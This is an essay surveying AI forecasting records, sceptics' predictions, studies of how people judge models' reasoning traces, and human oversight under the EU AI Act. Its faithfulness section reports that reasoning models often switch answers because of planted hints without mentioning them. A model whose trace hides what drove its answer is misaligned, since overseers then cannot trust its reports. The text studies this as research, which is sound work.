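In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems that his group had created, and on three other tests. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), he compared their predictions for June 2022 with the results. The best score on MATH at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected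 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely.

Scores on a test of video recognition also rose somewhat faster than forecast. The exception was a test of recognising images subtly altered to fool the program, where progress was slower than forecast.

The forecasters had predicted what the best score would be on 30 June 2022, and Google happened to publish the 50.3% result that day. Their forecast would have looked much better if Google had published a day later, but they hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025.

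AI researchers would probably have done worse. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, and at least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This evidence is anecdotal, because no sample of researchers had registered predictions.

A year later the order reversed. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked several sets of forecasts made in 2022. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt's own predictions came first, followed by a group of AI experts, then *superforecasters* (generalists with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events), and finally the original contest's forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as machine-learning researchers improving their calibration, but nobody had scored them the first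 time. Steinhardt suggests that experts who register forecasts may be better than other experts, and that people take more care over a written probability with money at stake than over a remark in a hallway.

Some of the experts' lead may also have come from knowing about recent results, rather than from better judgement of what a model can do. In their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they had missed Google's score of 50.3%. Another forecaster, in a comment on Steinhardt's post, reported withdrawing from the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

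Less formal predictions from the same period look worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that machine-learning experts surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in mid-2022 thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT came out a few months later and could write a passable one.

### Specialists against generalists

The superforecasters and AI experts in Steinhardt's ranking came from a larger tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, with 169 participants. It covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four of them were about what AI would achieve. One of the four was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard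 in July 2025. Another was about QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One outcome that the forecasters thought unlikely would be only weak evidence that their probabilities were wrong, but all four together are stronger evidence. If the experts' probabilities had been right, the chance of all four outcomes would have been at most 8.6%, the lowest of their four probabilities. If the outcomes were also independent, it would have been about 0.2%. The actual chance would be somewhere between these figures, because one good new model can raise every score at once. For the superforecasters, the upper limit is 2.3%.

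The experts were clearly closer than the superforecasters on AI, but this may not be because they understood the models better. On the tournament's green technology questions, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

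Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than the generalists did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, as we would expect if people who work on a technology simply tend to expect more of it. The AI experts may have had better reasons than the climate experts, but four questions are too few to show that.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But those questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change. The rule did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, and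 it would have failed badly on the four AI questions. So the public's poor overall score doesn't show that they were worse at predicting AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters could learn from several years of underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who predicted the best AI scores a year ahead. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less.

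| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

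These forecasts are much better, and one was too high. However, some of the starting scores were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%, so respondents who knew about o3 had less far to extrapolate.

The forecasters volunteered after seeing the survey on social media or in an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half was no more accurate than those who expected such machines later, which suggests that the group did not do well only because it was made up of enthusiasts forecasting in a year of fast progress.

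The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Knowing how well a model will score on a test seems to be of limited help in predicting how people will use it or what they will think of it.

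### Seven famous problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven unsolved math problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In June 2025 the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said in *What's next for AI and math* that AI was still "very far away" from contributing anything serious on the remaining six.

Many other experts agreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing survey of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of them answered questions in August and September 2025, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of these problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters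 and the public gave similar answers.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, and it had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

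Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the forecast alone doesn't show that the panel judged badly. Some of the reasons behind the low forecasts look worse in hindsight. One specialist wrote that the AI of the time did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Others thought that developers would need entirely new architectures, or that pattern matching could not produce the necessary creativity. These judgements about the nature of language models led people to expect failure.

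Other low forecasts were due to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Some panellists thought this made an early date almost impossible, so they could have believed that AI was about to solve all six problems and still answered "10%".

The experts on the panel also disagreed widely. The top quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited a claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore such announcements, and one cited Bridson instead. So to some extent the panellists were choosing which better-informed person to believe, as a layperson would have to.

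Some mathematicians have publicly changed their minds. In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet a colleague on whether AI would be able to write a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030, and put the chance at 25%. A year later he expected to lose, according to New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026). By then AI models had solved more than half of ten research questions in a challenge called First Proof. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the organisers had picked questions unlikely to have appeared in any training data.

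It is less clear how much credit the models alone deserve for this. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. In the terms of the earlier discussion, the system that proved the hypothesis was a mathematician and a model together. The proof would not count for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), for which 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, because the AI has to work independently and a journal has to publish the result. But Torres also reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

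### Where the public expected less

The public doesn't always agree with experts as closely as it did on the prize problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that, over the panel's first three surveys, experts generally predicted much faster progress than the public. Among the experts, computer scientists' predictions did not differ systematically from those of economists or policy researchers, which is a little surprising if technical expertise explains the gap between experts and the public.

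Most of these forecasts are for 2030 or later, so nobody can yet say which group was closer. One that may resolve sooner is when AI will beat superforecasters at predicting events, a question the Institute asked superforecasters themselves. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's summary made their answers sound more bullish about AI than the full report does. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and expected the systems to catch up in about six months.

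Good Judgment reports in *Not So Fast* that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also knows the work well.

### Things no language model could do

Some experts have named a task that they thought no language model could do. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got no sensible answer. They argued that no pure language model could solve the problem, because arithmetic, like meaning in general, requires connecting words to something outside language.

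The claim was out of date before they presented the paper that July. In May, OpenAI had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which describes GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only from text, but it reliably added and subtracted two-digit numbers and usually got three-digit problems right. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the three-digit problems they had used and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of the answers.

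Bender and Koller's more famous examples, the coconut catapult and the bear, are less decisive. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about both, but the argument was only about models that learn from text alone, and these chatbots have had other training. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes the examples as invitations to reject the idea that the octopus could keep up its deception. Such an invitation relies on readers' sense of what is possible, and in 2020 few readers had seen a model do anything similar.

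In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He thought that no text explains this, because everyone already knows it. Within about a year, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was giving the correct answer when asked what happens to the object. Its training text mostly ended in 2021, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from discussions of the interview.

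LeCun probably misjudged what text contains as much as what models can do. Few people write down that objects on a table move with it, but they write a great deal about spilled drinks, moving house and physics homework, and a model can combine these. LeCun's broader view is that systems trained on text have a poor grasp of the physical world and need a different design. One correct answer about a table doesn't refute that view, and asking a robot to clear the table would test it better.

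### Expecting too much

Experts have also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

The best-known recent case is Geoffrey Hinton's remark in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because he thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Programs have made the most progress in reading images. But radiologists also decide which scans patients need and discuss the findings with other doctors, and Hinton's technical expertise did not cover that work.

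In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google reviewed the evidence, rejected the claim and later dismissed him. The case shows that technical work on a chatbot doesn't prevent someone from attributing feelings to it, but not how often engineers do so. People often cite it as proof that experts can be fooled like anyone else, but Lemoine's claim was about experience in an existing system, which nobody can check, and he attributed it to religious beliefs rather than to science.

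### How much the mistakes prove

All of these stories are famous because somebody was wrong. If an expert correctly said in 2022 that models would still be failing at something in 2026, nobody has had a reason to repeat it. Underestimates are also easier to expose than overestimates, because one success refutes "a model will never do this", while someone who predicts that AI will do it "soon" can go on saying so indefinitely.

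The forecasting contests largely avoid this problem because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The 2021 contest, the 2022 tournament and the survey for 2025 together contain 13 forecasts of test scores or the Olympiad result. Nine were too low, two were too high and two were about right. The 13 forecasts are not all independent, since some cover the same benchmark in different years, but selective memory is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

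Researchers like to build benchmarks that current models fail, and companies then work to raise their scores on them. Because of this selection, progress on benchmarks may be faster than progress on abilities that nobody measures. Forecasters overestimated progress on the altered images, which may be a hint of this, but that is only one case.

The implications of a failed prediction for machine understanding depend on the account of understanding behind it. On an ability-based account, a sceptic who expected models to fail at new mathematics has underestimated them. Someone with a model-based account can accept every result and still doubt that the model represents the subject in the right way. The Riemann proof weakens this position somewhat, because Claude had no earlier proof to memorise, but a sceptic could credit part of the insight to Alpöge. The results don't count against someone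 who thinks that understanding requires experience, unless they predicted that a machine without experience would fail.

Many sceptics did predict that models would fail at particular tasks. Bender and Koller used arithmetic to illustrate their theory, and LeCun used his table example in the same way. When the illustration turns out to be false, the theory may still be true, but it can no longer be used to predict which tasks a model will fail at. A lawyer deciding whether to rely on a model's summary of a contract gets little help from being told that the model doesn't "really" understand, if that claim is compatible with any summary it might write.

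Predicting progress is also a different skill from judging a current model. Forecasters in 2021 knew exactly how badly models did on MATH that summer, but they were wrong about the following year. Similarly, Anthropic's staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI can do now but not about what it will be able to do in 2030. Skill at one kind of forecast doesn't seem to carry over very far to others, either. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions that have resolved had almost no correlation with how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was by 2100, so the record gives little reason to prefer either the optimists or the pessimists on that question.

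## Judging reasoning from the reasoning text a model shows

Many models now write out what look like the steps behind their answers, so someone deciding whether to trust a model can often look at more than its answer and its track record. A reader who sees a model list the facts of a legal problem, try one argument, write "wait" and try another will probably conclude that it is reasoning.

A *reasoning model* writes this trace before its answer, the same way it writes any other text. Because each new token depends on the text so far, later steps can use intermediate results from the trace, like numbers on scratch paper. Developers train these models largely by rewarding traces that end in correct answers. This favours text that helps produce the answer, whether or not it explains anything to a reader.

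Users often don't see the reasoning trace itself. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a product may instead show a summary written by a smaller model, or only labels such as "reflecting" and "planning". McDermott complained about programmers using names like these in their code.

A reasoning trace might lead people to credit a model with more reasoning without accurately describing the process that produced the answer, or it might describe that process accurately without changing their judgment.

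### Does a trace make a model seem to understand?

Reasoning text can lead people to attribute more understanding to a chatbot, even when the text had no part in producing the answer. For *Watching AI Think* (2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit or a difficult feeling. Some of them saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds before the advice appeared. The pane showed statements of good intentions that the researchers had GPT-4o write, not real reasoning traces. In one version, it showed a sentence or two about relying on expert knowledge. The prompt that generated the advice was the same for everyone. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot and statements such as "The chatbot understood my needs". The combined score averaged 72 out of 100 with the expert-sounding text and 62 with no text. Ratings of competence did not clearly differ.

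*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) used summaries of real traces. Its 559 participants solved ten law-school logic problems with help from models that got only five of them right. People who saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning trusted it slightly more than people who saw only its answers (3.8 against 3.6 out of 5). They solved no more problems (6.1 against 6.2), and both groups thought they had solved about eight. Both groups' confidence was equally poor at separating their own right answers from their wrong ones (AUC 0.59). A third group read full traces and solved only 5.5 problems, but it used a different model and had to press a button to see the final answer, so the traces may not have caused the lower score.

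Extra trust does some harm when people have information the model lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), Chen, Gao and Liang had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire. For half of the decisions, participants had a rating of the candidate's personality and knew that the AI lacked it. Participants made their own decision first, but showing the AI's reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77% to about 81%. The personality rating improved their accuracy by 18 percentage points when the reasoning was hidden and by 15 or 16 when it was visible. Brief and extensive reasoning had similar effects, whereas the length of explanations mattered in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

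Trust is a problem only when the answer is wrong, so it helps to look at right and wrong answers separately. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had 125 high-school graduates each judge eight answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers each person judged were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
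|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

These figures fit poorly with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative". People who saw a trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Treating acceptance as high confidence, their AUC was about 0.60, compared with 0.53 for people who saw only the answer. Arguments for and against the answer did equally well, partly by making people reject more wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, chance could explain many of these differences, but the study is still a reason to doubt that traces only inflate trust.

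### What readers can find in a trace

Readers can find some mistakes in a model's reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted a single error in some of GPT-5's traces and showed the traces to 50 people recruited in university classes. When the trace was plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct traces. When it began with an explicit plan, they found 57% of the errors and flagged 19% of the correct traces. Yet participants most often chose the version with a plan as their favourite. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the rates are rough.

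Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read one explanation of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that skipped a necessary step. They also reported errors in about 16% of the sound explanations. Omissions were the most common fault in the unedited model explanations the researchers examined. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors.

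These studies test whether readers can judge if the steps are valid. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) instead tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones. They took traces from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time, left the others in place and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced it. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

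In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. A reader asked which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters" might well pick the one that gives the length of a sprint. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that sentence, the model wrote "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

The example also shows that the test is narrow. The original question still gave the length of a sprint, so deleting a sentence that repeated it changed nothing. Deleting the filler changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its answer. Readers clearly couldn't tell which sentence affected the next one, but this is weaker evidence that they misjudge which facts an answer depends on, especially since these problems were easy for both models. Readers also did much better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen-3 (21%), so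 the difficulty depends partly on the model.

### Do specialists read traces better?

In the study by Levy and colleagues, people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28% and the others scored 30%. People who already knew about reasoning traces did no better than people who didn't. But the study did not specifically recruit AI researchers, who are most likely to know how a model uses its own text.

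A reasoning trace may help people who can't solve a problem themselves and distract people who can. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants said whether they could solve each problem before seeing the AI's answer. Those who said they couldn't judged the answer correctly 47% of the time without a trace and 59% with one. For those who said they knew the solution, the figures were 80% without a trace and 64% with one. These groups were very small, though, and the participants who said they knew the solution were not subject-matter experts.

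*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied specialists only. Three physicians compared reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 model, with and without tools such as literature search, on 315 cases and preferred the trace with tools in 84% of them. In one case, a woman had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. The model without tools recommended the standard drug, adenosine. The model with tools looked up a guideline, found that adenosine was unsafe for her and changed its recommendation, a check that gives physicians good reason to prefer its trace.

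Yan and colleagues also report that physicians over-relied on some wrong answers, but they counted it as over-reliance whenever a physician ranked a wrong answer first among three. The physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so this may not be over-reliance.

The most direct comparison of specialists and non-specialists is *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which had them judge tutoring situations. Written reasoning made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. Novices tended to accept too many, while experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct ones. The two groups seem to differ more in general scepticism than in their ability to tell good suggestions from bad. However, the study tested explanations of an AI's advice, which may not have been the traces of a reasoning model.

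### Does the trace describe what produced the answer?

Researchers call a reasoning trace *faithful* if its steps correspond to the process that led to the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they often test for faithfulness with a hint. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a suggested answer added to the prompt, and look for cases where the model switches to the suggestion. In those cases, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

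In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. This rate can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A user who saw the model point out several harmful hints might reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to mention helpful ones too.

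Unfaithfulness also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. In a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models, described in Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the steps had almost no effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and the rates may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

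In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that nobody should call this text "thinking". They argue that the name misleads people about what the models are and how to use them, and leads researchers to ask poor questions. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) accepts that traces improve models' performance but denies that they must therefore mean anything to a reader. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which traces that made no sense as reasoning still led to correct answers. If that can happen, a trace's usefulness to the model is not evidence that its words describe how the model got the answer.

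This is a good objection to a common inference, but it doesn't show that ordinary traces are uninformative. METR argued in 2025 that traces may be highly informative even if they are unfaithful in the sense of leaving out some influence on the answer. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in the trace. But if the model can complete a long calculation only by writing intermediate results and reading them back, those results must appear. A trace could therefore be a good guide to the difficult steps even if it is a poor guide to simple influences such as a hint.

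*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports part of this reply. It found that models' explanations of their own answers make their behaviour easier to predict, which is the kind of information a well-calibrated user needs. Explanations given with answers were more useful for this than the raw traces, which were on average more than five times as long. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers test traces for faithfulness and report the result when they use them as evidence of reasoning, but most users can't run such a test.

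### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Experts can look at the same results and disagree about whether a model reasons. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared models that write a reasoning trace with similar models that don't. They used puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

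On small puzzles, the models without a trace did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The argument from these scores to a limit on reasoning goes roughly as follows:

- The same method solves the puzzle at every size.
- A model that had the method and could apply it would therefore still succeed on large puzzles.
- The models failed completely on large puzzles.
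- So they lacked a general method, or could not apply it.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the tests measured other things besides reasoning. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The tested models could not list all the moves for 15 disks in one reply. Some of the other puzzles had no solution. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long solution may only repeat a simple rule.

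The output limit can't explain failures on puzzles whose solutions would have fitted within it, but occasional slips might. If a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the solution, it would solve about 97% of puzzles with 5 disks, 36% with 10 and practically none with 15. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse both from a model that knows the method but sometimes slips and from one that never knew it.

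This doesn't show that the models knew the method. The reply suggests accepting solutions in other forms, which could include a short program that prints the moves. A model that could write the program but not the full list would know the method but fail to carry it out. Experts who agreed about what such a model can do would still disagree about whether it can reason, because some would require a reasoner to be able to follow its own method.

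The models in the Apple study are now old. The 17-million-line proof that Alpöge produced with Claude makes it hard to believe that people can produce only short correct arguments with a language model. But Alpöge and Claude could make repeated attempts and have a program check every step, whereas the puzzle tests required every move in a single reply. The proof is little evidence of how a current model would do on 15 disks without such help. It is evidence against reading the 2025 collapse as a sign that models would soon stop making progress on hard problems.

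## What this means for human oversight of AI

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions often put a person in charge of checking it. A loan officer reviews a model's credit recommendations, for example, or a doctor approves its diagnoses. It seems natural to give this job to experts, and the argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

- Experts tell a model's good output from its bad output better than other people do.
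- They keep this advantage when the model's work is better than their own.
- They act on their judgement even when they are short of time.
- Their institutions give them the time and authority to refuse.
- So experts will stop mistakes that would otherwise do harm.

The evidence on these premises is about whether people can tell right output from wrong, so it concerns understanding in the ability-based sense. A loan officer doesn't need to know whether the model has experiences. Knowing what the model represents could matter more when the officer has to guess how it will handle an untested kind of applicant.

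### Where the evidence for experts runs out

The dermatology study showed that experts have some ability to tell good output from bad. But the clinician trials didn't give laypeople the same advice, and in the tutoring study experienced tutors seemed to differ from novices more in scepticism than in discernment. The claim that experts are better judges than laypeople therefore depends largely on the argument that someone who can work out an answer can compare it with the model's.

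When the model is better than the expert, comparing their answers is useful for finding which of the model's answers to check. In the earlier example, the expert is right 80% of the time and the model 95%, so the expert should usually defer. But the two disagree on only about 24% of the questions, and those include about 93% of the model's mistakes. This helps only if the disagreements are settled by something more reliable than the expert's opinion, such as a laboratory test, a second specialist or a program that checks a proof.

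In practice the alarm would miss more errors, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for experts too, as they were in the dermatology study. The alarm also becomes less credible as models improve. In the example, there are about four false alarms for each real one. If the model were right 99% of the time, there would be about 21 false alarms for each real one.

There is less evidence about time pressure. Programmers' reviews took longer after their companies adopted AI, which suggests that careful checking takes time. The doctors in the Pakistani trial worked to a time limit, but nobody compared them with doctors who had longer. People probably check less when rushed, but these studies can't show how much worse their judgement gets, or whether experts' judgement suffers less than other people's.

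### What the law asks for

Whether overseers have the time and authority to refuse depends on their employers, and the European Union has legislated about this. Its AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although many of its duties start later. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the oversight provision, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

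The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to requiring the last premise of the argument by law.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a more general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must still support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that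 anyone reaches a particular level. This may not be a great loss, since a short text about ChatGPT helped the students who read it very little.

Article 14 requires providers to enable good oversight, but it does not require overseers to judge well. Providers must help overseers guard against relying on a system too much (automation bias). There is no matching clause about relying on it too little, as an overseer would by rejecting a third of all recommendations at random.

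The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. If each checker confirms 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 81% of true matches but only 4% of false ones. Requiring a second checker therefore makes confirmed matches more reliable, but it also means more true matches are rejected. If the same resemblance fools both checkers, the second adds little protection.

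### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies prescribe. As a result, Green argued, the policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty tools and lets both agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

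Oversight could do harm even if the overseer catches some mistakes. For example, a benefits agency might be considering a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases. Officials assume that caseworkers will catch nine in ten of these errors, leaving an error rate of 1%, so they buy the tool. The caseworkers actually catch two in ten, which leaves 8%. Their checks make the tool slightly safer, but the agency would not have bought it without them.

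Green also told the Financial Times that overseers fail because they are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, says that teams asked to show who oversees a system tend to point to an organisational chart. The article gives no data for this, but it describes how a company could name a competent overseer without giving that person any time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, but doubts that having a person look at the output is enough to preserve accountability.

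One reply is that Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too general. Green was writing before ChatGPT, and people's ability to spot errors varies a great deal with the task and the help they get. A person who can halt a system can also stop large failures, such as a tool rejecting every applicant for days, which take much less skill to notice than a single wrong rejection.

Another reply is to make "effective" oversight measurable by an authority. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the need for clear standards. An obvious test would be to mix cases with known answers into an overseer's normal work. The test would have to include correct recommendations as well as faulty ones, or an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It would also need a fair number of cases. If an overseer catches 60% of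 errors, a test with 20 planted errors could easily put the figure anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

This reply accepts much of Green's position. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the justification then go through democratic review and approval. A test of overseers would supply the evidence that oversight works. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen before that test. Green seems right that the agency shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt, since requiring it to name an overseer is reassuring only if someone has checked what that overseer catches.

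### Letting faults through and turning good work away

An overseer who overestimates how much a model understands will miss some of its errors. For example, a doctor who thinks a model understands kidney disease may approve a dangerous dose. The harm is often visible and easy to trace back to that decision.

An overseer who underestimates how much an AI understands may ignore its good advice. This harm is harder to see, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis that a doctor dismissed unless the patient gets worse. Underestimating the AI was still the more common error in the dermatology study.

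Under-attribution can also leave people unprepared for what a system can do. A security manager who believes that a model merely completes text and cannot plan may see no harm in giving it passwords to the company's servers. If the belief is wrong, the manager's scepticism has made the company less safe. Forecasters tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks, which suggests that this danger is realistic. Low expectations are therefore not a safe default, because they can make people careless about a model's access and powers even while making them cautious about accepting its answers.

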